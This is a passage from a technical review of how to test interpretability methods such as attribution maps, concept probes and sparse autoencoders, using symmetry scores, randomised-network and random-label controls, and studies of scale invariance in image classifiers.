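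With so few concepts, the scores are also coarse. With two concepts, the agreement for a single shifted image of clothing can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The ECG concepts are types of abnormal heartbeat, and one of them, fusion beats, makes up 0.7% of the original training data. A detector that fired at random at that rate would give the same output for a trace and its shifted version 98.6% of the time.

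### When the model is only nearly invariant

The researchers also studied networks whose symmetry was imperfect. In the networks for heartbeat and clothing data, they replaced the step that averages over all positions with one that keeps every position separate, then trained one version with shifted copies of the data and one without. The networks trained with shifted copies were almost invariant, but their attribution maps were often far from equivariant. Similarly, the WideResNets' predictions stayed nearly invariant during training while the equivariance of their gradients collapsed.

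Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to keep a high score, and they describe the drop as a weakness of the attribution methods. But a small error in the output can hide a large error in the gradient. Take

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)).

Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the output by more than 0.02, but at the point (1, 1) the gradient is (11, −9), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives scores of 11 and −9. Swapping the inputs leaves this point unchanged, so an equivariant map would have to score both features equally. The map fails this test, yet it describes the function correctly, because a tiny increase in x₁ raises the output and one in x₂ lowers it.

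Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of trained image classifiers vary considerably with the random starting weights. As a result, DeepLIFT, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad could all give qualitatively different maps.

Methods that replace features and measure the output are more stable in one respect. If transforming an input, with or without a replaced feature, changes the output by at most 0.02, each score can change by at most 0.04. But replacing a single pixel may change the output by only 0.001, so the error can be much larger than the score itself. Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of a map, so a tester who checks only similarity will miss that the scores were tiny. The tester should therefore also check the size of the scores, and measure directly whether the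 network responds to small changes in the same way before and after the transformation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated part of the test on CINIC-10, which contains photographs unlike those the STL10 network had trained on. The group has eight members, so the last column uses the formula above to remove the identity.

| Method | Reported score | Without the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.85 |
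| DeepLift | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gradient Shap | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Influence functions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TracIn | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SimplEx, equivariant layer | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SimplEx, invariant layer | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Activation similarity, equivariant layer | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Activation similarity, invariant layer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The attribution methods' scores are much closer together here than on the exactly invariant networks. The guarantee for integrated gradients no longer holds, and it scores only 0.06 higher than Gradient Shap. The two activation-based methods differ more, even at the same nominally invariant layer. SimplEx may score lower because several mixtures of training examples can reconstruct the activations almost equally well, so a slight change in the activations selects a different mixture.

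An older measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in an explanation under tiny changes to the input. On the augmented heartbeat network, inputs with higher sensitivity tended to have lower Equiv scores, with correlations from −0.23 for Feature Ablation to −0.62 for integrated gradients. Even the strongest correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained, so the symmetry scores add information. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023) also goes beyond deliberately chosen tiny changes by studying explanations under everyday image alterations, which are often unintentional.

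### Averaging explanations over the group

A method that fails a symmetry test is easy to repair. Crabbé and van der Schaar average its explanations over the whole orbit:

ē(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx).

This average is exactly invariant, like the average of a network's outputs over quarter turns. In experiments on heartbeat and clothing data, the Inv scores of both concept methods, CAR and CAV, rose steadily as the average included more shifts, and reached 1 when it included all of them. CAR's score rose faster than CAV's.

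Attribution maps have to be moved back to the original position before they are averaged. The peak in the map (0, 4, 0, 0) moves with every shift, so the plain average over four shifts is (1, 1, 1, 1), which no longer shows where the peak is. Moving each map back with (g′)⁻¹ gives the average (1/|G|) Σ (g′)⁻¹e(gx), which is equivariant.

Averaging can make an explanation more accurate as well as more consistent. If the correct concept score is 1 at all four orientations of an image and a probe gives 3, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 1, which is correct. In general, if the correct score is the same throughout the orbit, the mean squared error of the original scores equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. Averaging removes the variance but leaves any error that the orientations share.

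Averaging improves the scores over the orbit as a whole, but not necessarily for the image the user cares about. Suppose the correct score is 1, and a probe gives 1 for the upright image and 4, 1 and 2 for the other orientations. Replacing each score with the average, 2, reduces the mean squared error from 2.5 to 1, but makes the upright score wrong. This could easily happen with a probe trained on upright photographs.

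Averaging does more harm when the correct explanation should change under the symmetry. A perfect "facing left" detector gives 1 for a photograph of something facing left and 0 for its mirror image, and the average gives ½ for both. If the network depends on orientation, averaging the explanations hides that dependence. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend averaging only for invariant models, and prefer methods that are invariant by design. They interpret an averaged concept detector's output as the share of the orbit in which the detector finds the concept, which is a weaker claim than saying that the concept is present.

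After averaging, the symmetry score is no longer evidence about the method, because even random concept labels would score 1 if they were fixed for each input. The tester should report the score from before averaging and use a different test to check whether averaging helped, such as whether averaged attribution scores predict the effect of removing parts of the image better than unaveraged ones do.

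### From the guidelines to a verdict

Crabbé and van der Schaar draw five guidelines from their study:

1. Use attribution methods with a baseline that the symmetry leaves unchanged.
2. For example importance, use a loss-based method, or an activation-based method at an invariant layer.
3. Fit concept classifiers at an invariant layer.
4. If a method still isn't invariant and the model is, average over as many symmetries as the desired score requires.
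5. Do not assume that a method that is robust on an invariant model will be robust on a nearly invariant one.

These guidelines are for obtaining consistent explanations, and some of them would make a test uninformative. For example, a tester who moved every concept classifier to an invariant layer would learn nothing about the classifiers, because all of them would pass. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the scores as one of several criteria that an evaluation should combine.

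In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose defining interpretability itself through four symmetries, which concern the relation between a model and its user more than changes to the input. One requires that translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting the output give the same result as running the model and translating its answer. Another requires an interpretable model to keep only the information the task needs. Attribution maps do not guarantee this because they score the original inputs. Integrated gradients can therefore pass Crabbé and van der Schaar's test without meeting this requirement.

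*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) replies that the proposal does not specify how a violated symmetry causes a concrete failure in an existing method. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers focus on the symmetries that people find easy to interpret. Both criticisms partly apply to the Inv and Equiv scores. An Equiv score of 0.81 does not show what mistake a user would make. Similarly, a test of quarter turns covers only a transformation that someone thought to try.

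A tester can narrow the first gap by scoring the conclusion a user would draw from the explanation. For example, an expected map of (5, 4, 0) and an actual map of (4, 5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a user looking for the most important feature would pick the second feature instead of the first. Counting how often the top feature differs from the expected one would catch this error. If the user only wants to know which features the model ignores, they would reach the same answer from either map.

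## Controls for methods that pass for the wrong reason

A method that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect Inv score. The "map" that copied an ECG trace gets a perfect Equiv score for shifts. So does an edge detector, which marks places where neighbouring pixels differ, because the edges move with the image.

None of these methods uses the network. An explanation can therefore be consistent without being faithful, that is, without describing what the network computes. Testing for faithfulness requires changing something else, such as the network's weights, the labels, the meaning of the input or the activations, and checking whether the explanation changes too.

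### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) observed that some popular attribution methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector. The paper's test compares a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for the same network with random weights. If the maps are similar, the method appears insensitive to what the network learned.

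"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's weights block by block, starting from the output. This changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, gave the same maps however many layers were randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps.

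The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. Their maps of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. For the pixels (0, 0, 8, 6), a trained network with gradient (2, −1, 3, 1) gives the map (0, 0, 24, 6), and a random one with gradient (−1, 4, −2, −3) gives (0, 0, −16, −18). Both maps have nonzero scores at the same two pixels, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights are.

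Similar saliency maps for a trained network and a random one do not always mean the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map could highlight it for both networks. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, some images contained a rectangle or circle as well as a digit, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. It therefore passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients, although the evidence consists of example maps compared by eye.

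A saliency map can change when a network's weights are randomised even if the method is poor at describing what the trained network had learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, so the map could change because it became noisier. The order of randomisation also matters. When only the last layers are random, the early layers still contain what they learned, so a map that keeps some of its structure may be accurate.

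In symmetry tests, the tester should compare the maps from the trained and randomized networks rather than the maps' Equiv scores. A network with built-in invariance stays invariant whatever its weights, so a correct method also gets a perfect score on the randomized network.

One random network is also too few to show how much the results vary by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the large number of comparisons, standard analyses found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The paper proposes applying an interpretability method to B random networks as well as the trained one. If T measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, then

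p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as for the trained one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = 4/100 = 0.04.

The paper applied this test, which measures what training added, to BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise words such as "awful". Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those of the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already available in the word embeddings.

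### Random labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images, with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for such a network as for a normally trained one, it cannot be explaining the relation between images and their correct labels. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a user could easily have found them plausible.

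Controls for probes keep the network fixed and randomise only the probe's labels. If the labels are simply shuffled, a probe learns nothing it can apply to new examples. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task is stricter because it gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed on new sentences by memorising words. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

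Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 35 and 4 percentage points. The larger probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its higher accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence of how the network organises words.

A similar control works for symmetries. The tester gives each photograph a random label, the same one for all four of its quarter-turn rotations, and fits a probe to these labels. If the probe is flexible enough to memorise the labels, it will be invariant on its training photographs without representing any concept. The tester should therefore measure both accuracy and invariance on new photographs.

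### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each latent from the text that activated it, then used the description to predict where else the latent would be active. The predictions were often about as good for the random models as for the trained ones, although the gap between random and trained was wider for small models. In a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the predictions were close to chance.

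The control suggests that SAEs can find easily described latents in a random network because the network usually treats a word consistently, which allows a latent to be active only for that word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across different words. A latent active for one word has an entropy of 0 bits, while one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but it tended to stay lower in the random models.

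Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results of Heap and colleagues but attributes them partly to the automated labelling. This is compatible with the paper's own conclusion, which is about what high labelling scores can prove. In a symmetry test, a paraphrase should therefore replace the important words, because otherwise a latent that detects a single word could pass as one that represents a meaning.

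Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together an average of about 20 to make each activation vector. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as features do in real networks. The reconstructions from all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

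When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Unlike real features, the artificial directions occurred independently of each other, but tests with correlated features gave a similar ranking of the four types.

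Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines on real language models. The first fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. The second fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, trained the dictionary's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table gives the main results.

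| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's answer, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

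No single baseline achieved all these results, so the baselines are less impressive than they look in the table. For one type of SAE, the probing score of 0.69 came from the baseline with fixed directions, which scored only 0.55 on causal editing. The editing score of 0.73 came from the soft-frozen baseline, which scored 0.66 on probing. The soft-frozen directions are also far from purely random, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction orthogonal to that starting point. Across the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

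Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. That narrower conclusion is sound, because a score of 0.72 means little unless the tester knows what a partly random SAE would score. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports it by auditing SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its metrics, neither in the table, were too unreliable to use, and the rest varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

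### Probes that detect a correlated cue

Random baselines can't detect when a probe has picked up real structure but is labelled with the wrong concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with an image classifier and 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe, collected images in which it wrongly detected the object, and then trained a second probe to recognise those images.

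The second probe never saw the object in training, yet it detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar rooms. Some of the overlap may be legitimate, because an image mistaken for a horse could show a cow, which has many of the same features. But visualisations of the probe for "car" also showed roads and vegetation.

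Putting random backgrounds in the test images lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%. The accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. Part of the larger drop may come from the network itself, since an object pasted onto a random background looks unnatural.

A symmetry test would have missed most of this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mirrored each image and measured how far the activations moved along the concept vector, relative to how far they moved overall:

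R = 1 − average of |v · Δh| / ‖Δh‖,

where v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and Δh is the change in the activations. The ordinary probes scored 0.989, and all ten types of probe in the study scored at least 0.983. These scores look excellent, but in a space of 100,000 dimensions, which is about the size of this layer for an ordinary photograph, a randomly chosen direction would score about 0.997. Nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given change. The tester should therefore compare this score with the score for random directions, or divide the change in the concept score by its typical difference between images.

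### Edits that should change the explanation

The controls so far change the network, the labels or the method. A tester can also edit the input in a way that should change the explanation (a "must-change" edit). A matched meaning-changing edit is a must-change edit about as large as the change the symmetry makes.

For example, "The bridge opened prior to the war" is a paraphrase of "The bridge opened before the war," and "The bridge opened after the war" is a matched edit. A concept score for "earlier than the war" should stay the same for the paraphrase and change for the edit.

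To score a method on many such statements, the tester measures how far the explanation moves each time. Let d_same be the distance between the explanations of a statement and its paraphrase, and d_changed the distance between those of a statement and its edited version. The separation score is

P(d_changed > d_same) + ½ P(d_changed = d_same),

where each probability is the share of all comparisons between one changed pair and one same-meaning pair. Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve. A score of 1 means that every change in meaning moved the explanation further than any paraphrase did, and 0.5 is what a method would get by chance. If the explanation should be equivariant, d_same is the distance from the expected explanation, g′e(x), instead of from the original.

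The table gives made-up distances for four statements and two methods. Both methods respond to the paraphrases in the same way.

| Statement | Paraphrase, both methods | Edit, method A | Edit, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The average distance for paraphrases is 0.15 for both methods, so they tie on invariance. Pairing each of the four edits with each of the four paraphrases gives 16 comparisons. For method A, the first three edits have larger distances than all four paraphrases, and the last has a larger distance than two of them, so the score is 14/16 = 0.875. For method B, the edit has the larger distance in four comparisons and ties in eight. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (4 + 4)/16 = 0.5. A constant explanation ties every comparison and also scores 0.5.

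The paraphrases and the meaning-changing edits must be similar in size, or the score may only measure size. For example, a method whose "explanation" just lists the words in the sentence gets a perfect score if the paraphrases replace one word and the meaning-changing edits replace four. The safest design makes the paraphrases slightly larger than the meaning-changing edits, so that a method that responds only to size scores below 0.5.

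The same idea distinguishes an edge detector's map from a correct one. Suppose the network has to name the digit in images that contain a digit and a shape. The tester can replace the shape in one copy of an image and the digit in another. The edge detector's map changes about equally in both copies. A correct map should change mainly when the digit does, because it gives the shape little weight.

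The tester also has to check that the network responds to the edit. If the network gives the same output for "before" and "after", a faithful explanation may also stay the same, so that pair shouldn't count against the method.

A method can get a perfect separation score while revealing nothing about how the network reached its answers. If the network answers every item correctly, a method that simply copied those answers would respond to every change in meaning and ignore every paraphrase. Its output would also change when the weights were randomized, so it would pass a weight-randomization check too.

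### Keeping a transformation in reserve

Testers cannot validate a method with a transformation they already used to fit it, select it or average its outputs. Averaging is the clearest case because it guarantees a perfect symmetry score. A probe trained on photographs and their mirror images has also learned to treat them alike. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a robustness score loses its diagnostic value if the probe was trained on the same kind of altered image. For the same reason, contrast-consistent search, which fits a truth probe to statements and their negations, needs a test other than negation.

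A useless probe can pass a symmetry test by chance if the tester tries enough probes, which is easy to overlook. If 20 useless probes each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Repeating the test on new images would expose most of these lucky passes. But a probe that the tester fitted to the transformation may pass on new images too, because it can learn the invariance without learning the concept.

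The tester should therefore hold out a different transformation, and it must not follow from the ones already used. If an explanation is the same after any quarter turn, it must also be the same after a half turn, since a half turn is two quarter turns:

e(g²x) = e(gx) = e(x).

A half turn is two quarter turns, so it would test nothing new. Mirroring would add a new test, because no combination of quarter turns produces a mirror image. For text, the tester could fit a probe with paraphrases from one model and hold out translations. The tester also needs to fix the layer and the cut-off for a pass before running the held-out test.

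### Testing whether the network uses a direction

A probe can pass all these tests by reading something that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer stores the same quantity twice, h = (a, a), and the rest of the network uses only the first entry. A probe that reads the second entry is just as accurate, as stable under the symmetry and as sensitive to meaning as one that reads the first. To distinguish them, the tester has to intervene by changing the activations and running the rest of the network. Adding 1 to an entry changes the output only if it is the first entry.

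For a concept vector w of length 1, the tester can replace the score on an input x with the score on an edited version x′:

h(x) + (w · h(x′) − w · h(x)) w.

If the network uses this direction for the concept, the intervention should move the output towards the network's output for x′. Changes of the same size in random directions should have less effect. The tester can then repeat the intervention on gx, a transformed version of x. If the model and the concept are both invariant under g, the intervention should have a similar effect on gx.

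An intervention can also change more than the tester intended. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of SAE on activations from two language models. Most latents predicted only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten latents. By these measures, the concepts looked well separated.

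Mueller and colleagues then steered the model by raising the latent most strongly correlated with each concept to five times its highest normal activation, and measured the effect with probes on the last layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others, and is unrelated to the selectivity score for control tasks. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. For positive sentiment, the other three concepts have a total of eight possible values, so a score of 0.29 would mean that the average side effect was 43% as large as the intended effect.

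The side effects did not come from latents interfering with each other, since steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Such strong steering may have pushed the activations outside their usual range, and the probes themselves may have relied on correlated cues. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a latent can predict one concept and influence several. A tester who intervenes on a "sentiment" direction should therefore also measure concepts that ought to stay the same.

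A network may still use a direction even if intervening on it has no effect. Suppose the output is the larger of two entries, and both equal a. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still equals a. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of redundancy in language models, where other parts of a network can compensate for a removed part. The tester can look for redundancy by changing several directions together.

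## Tests of concept vectors with object size and rotation

Photographing a bird from farther away makes it smaller in the image but doesn't change the correct label. A concept vector for "bird" should therefore give about the same score at any distance. A concept vector for the bird's size in the image should give a score that changes with that size, which a tester can measure directly.

### Reading object size from each layer

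Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, carried out the clearest early test of this kind. They studied two convolutional image classifiers, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, using photographs that each contained one albatross, one kite (the bird) or one racing car. They defined an object's scale as

r = area of the box around the object / area of the whole image.

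A distant albatross had r = 0.006, and one that nearly filled the frame had r = 0.975.

For each layer, they averaged every channel's activations over all positions in the image. They then fitted a vector v so that v · h(x), plus a constant, predicted r. Such a vector is called a regression concept vector, because it represents a quantity instead of something that is either present or absent. They fitted it on 70% of the photographs and used the rest to calculate

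R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

The table gives the average R² over 25 runs for albatrosses in InceptionV3, from the earliest block of layers to the latest. The last two columns are baselines, one using a network with random weights and the other using sizes shuffled among the photographs.

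| Block | Channels | Trained network | Random weights | Shuffled sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed0 | 256 | −0.72 | −283 | −5.75 |
| mixed1 | 288 | −2.39 | −331 | −20.1 |
| mixed2 | 288 | −3.12 | −14.4 | −20.6 |
| mixed3 | 768 | 0.59 | −0.47 | −1.81 |
| mixed4 | 768 | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.66 |
| mixed5 | 768 | 0.70 | −0.53 | −1.68 |
| mixed6 | 768 | 0.79 | −0.54 | −1.62 |
| mixed7 | 768 | 0.73 | −0.66 | −1.45 |
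| mixed8 | 1,280 | 0.84 | −0.06 | −0.98 |
| mixed9 | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.06 | −0.73 |
| mixed10 | 2,048 | 0.54 | 0.08 | −1.24 |
| Before softmax | 1,000 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −3.90 |

Size was easiest to read at mixed8, and R² fell to about zero just before the softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into probabilities. Results were similar for the other two classes and for ResNet50. R² never exceeded 0.08 with random weights, so the readable representation of size came from training. Graziani and colleagues conclude that the networks become invariant to scale only in their last layers.

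The evidence for the peak is stronger than the evidence that size information is missing at either end of the network. Graziani and colleagues attribute the low early values to the small part of the image that affects each early unit, but the regression probably contributed too. They had only about 309 albatross photographs for fitting, and least squares becomes unstable when the number of coefficients is close to the number of examples. If the sizes are unrelated to k normally distributed activations, a regression fitted to n photographs has an expected R² of about −k/(n − k − 2). That is −5 for mixed0 and −15 for the next two blocks, not far from the values for shuffled sizes.

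With the true sizes, the squared error was 16–25% of the error with shuffled sizes in those three blocks, and 23% before the softmax. These layers may therefore contain more information about size than R² indicates. A negative R² shows only that this regression failed, not that the layer is invariant to size. The fall from 0.84 to 0.54 is more reliable, because mixed8 to mixed10 have far more channels than there were photographs.

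### Image size and object size

Resizing each photograph would have been a simpler way to vary object size, but Graziani and colleagues avoided it because a network can also respond to the size of the image itself. They showed this with two controls. In the first, they took photographs in which the object filled the frame and resized them to widths between 75 and 500 pixels. The average probability of the correct class was roughly constant from 175 to 300 pixels, a range that includes the 299 pixels used in training. In the second, they repeated the test with smaller objects. The results hardly changed, so image size affected the predictions more than object size did.

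The second control used white noise, which contains no object. Graziani and colleagues fitted a regression on five noise images of different sizes, and it predicted the widths of 20 others almost perfectly from their activations at mixed0.

The cause is padding, the zeros that convolutional layers add around the image so that their filters can reach its edges. Units near the edge respond to those zeros. On a 10 × 10 grid, 36% of positions lie on the edge, compared with 19% on a 20 × 20 grid, so the average activation depends on the size of the grid. When Graziani and colleagues averaged only the units whose receptive fields lay entirely inside the image, R² fell below zero. A network's architecture can therefore make image size readable even when the image is empty, whereas the network has to learn to represent object size. For the main experiment, Graziani and colleagues kept every image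 at 299 × 299 pixels and relied on natural differences between photographs.

Natural differences in object size avoid the artifacts of resizing but introduce other cues. For example, close-ups often have blurred backgrounds, and the regression could use the blur to predict size. Averaging activations over positions creates another cue. If a unit's activation is 1 wherever it detects feathers and 0 elsewhere, its average is the share of the image that feathers cover.

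Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, tested whether a concept vector for object size works across classes by fitting it on albatrosses and applying it to other classes. They used the layer mixed8 and measured size as the square root of r. R² was 0.84 for new albatross images, 0.67 for kites and 0.09 for racing cars. They then added a penalty that left only about 40 of the 1,280 channels in use. This hardly changed the result for albatrosses, but it raised R² to 0.75 for kites and 0.56 for racing cars.

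Andrearczyk and colleagues conclude that some channels represent size regardless of the object, because channels that detect feathers should be of little use for measuring cars. Some of the transfer to cars could also come from channels that respond to plain background. The experiment still shows why a tester should try a concept vector on unfamiliar classes, since the unpenalised vector performed very well on albatrosses but was nearly useless on cars.

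### Removing the layers where size fades

Graziani and colleagues also checked their result on a practical task. In microscope images of breast tissue, the size of the cell nuclei matters for diagnosis, so scale invariance learned from ordinary photographs could be harmful. If the regression had correctly located where size information fades, removing the later layers should help a network estimate nucleus size.

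They cut InceptionV3 after mixed8 and ResNet50 one block before its end, then trained the shortened networks to predict the average nucleus area in each image. They also used the predicted area to estimate the microscope's magnification. The 69,019 images came from 141 slides at seven magnifications. The table gives averages over ten runs. Kappa measures how well the estimated and true magnifications agree beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

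| Network | Error in nucleus area (pixels) | Kappa for magnification |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, pretrained | 81.85 | 0.435 |
| InceptionV3, trained from scratch | 82.30 | 0.560 |
| InceptionV3, pretrained and cut | 54.93 | 0.571 |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 70.08 | 0.610 |
| ResNet50, trained from scratch | 95.66 | 0.461 |
| ResNet50, pretrained and cut | 54.76 | 0.623 |

Cutting the networks at the chosen layer reduced the error in nucleus area by 33% for InceptionV3 and 22% for ResNet50. This is useful evidence because the layer was chosen using photographs of birds and cars, then tested on an unrelated kind of image. However, cutting also reduced the number of trainable parameters, by 51% and 19%, and removed the layers most specialised for classifying photographs. Cutting the networks at several other layers would show whether the error follows R² or just falls as the network gets shorter.

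### Body parts at different distances

Schwalbe (2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*. She fitted concept vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in the classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and in Mask R-CNN, which detects and outlines objects. She used each vector to score every position in an image and so locate the body part. She also estimated each person's height in pixels from their joint positions and used it to sort people into "far", "middle" and "close".

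Concept vectors fitted on all three size groups together worked about equally well for each group, after allowing for the measure's heavier penalty for errors on small objects. A vector fitted on one group alone was sometimes worse than the combined vector, even for that group. In the best-performing layers, the single-group vectors had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the combined vector, and the vector for the "far" group differed from it most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks represent body parts in a mostly size-invariant way.

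Both findings can hold because they concern different directions in activation space. Suppose one unit responds to close hands and another to far hands, so that a close hand gives (1, 0), a far hand gives (0, 1) and no hand gives (0, 0). The dot product with (1, 1) is 1 for either hand and 0 for no hand, so this vector detects hands at both distances. The dot product with (1, −1) is 1 for the close hand and −1 for the far one, so this vector distinguishes the two sizes using the same units.

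The two studies also treated position differently. Graziani and colleagues averaged over positions, which can reveal an object's size even when the detector is invariant to size at each position. For example, suppose a perfect hand detector scores 1 wherever there is a hand and 0 elsewhere. Its score at any one position on the hand does not depend on the hand's size, but its average over an 8 × 8 grid rises from 4/64 to 16/64 when the hand covers 16 positions instead of 4.

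The example with two units also shows that a cosine similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of invariance. A vector fitted only on close hands could be (1, 0), and one fitted only on far hands could be (0, 1). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), although the two are orthogonal and neither detects hands at the other distance. Applying the "far" vector to close people would be a more direct test.

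Concept vectors also vary for reasons unrelated to size. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) measures this variation by refitting a vector from different starting points and training samples, then averaging the cosine similarity between the results. Andrearczyk and colleagues found that two size vectors fitted on different albatross photographs had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, even though such vectors predicted size well. Anyone comparing vectors across sizes needs the similarity between refitted vectors as a baseline, because a low similarity may only reflect noise in the fitting.

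### Rescaled patches produce the wrong concepts

Some methods look for concepts that users haven't specified in advance. A popular one, ACE, cuts images into irregular patches, fills the space around each patch with grey and enlarges the result to the network's input size. It then groups patches with similar activations and treats each group as a concept. Finally, it calculates an importance score for each concept, which is the share of images in a class whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept.

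Enlarging a patch is valid only if scale makes no difference. In factory inspection the camera is fixed, so a small hole may be part of the design while a large one is a defect. If ACE enlarges a patch sixfold, a 5-pixel hole becomes a 30-pixel hole, and the network may respond as it would to a different feature. The grey filling also adds edges not in the photograph.

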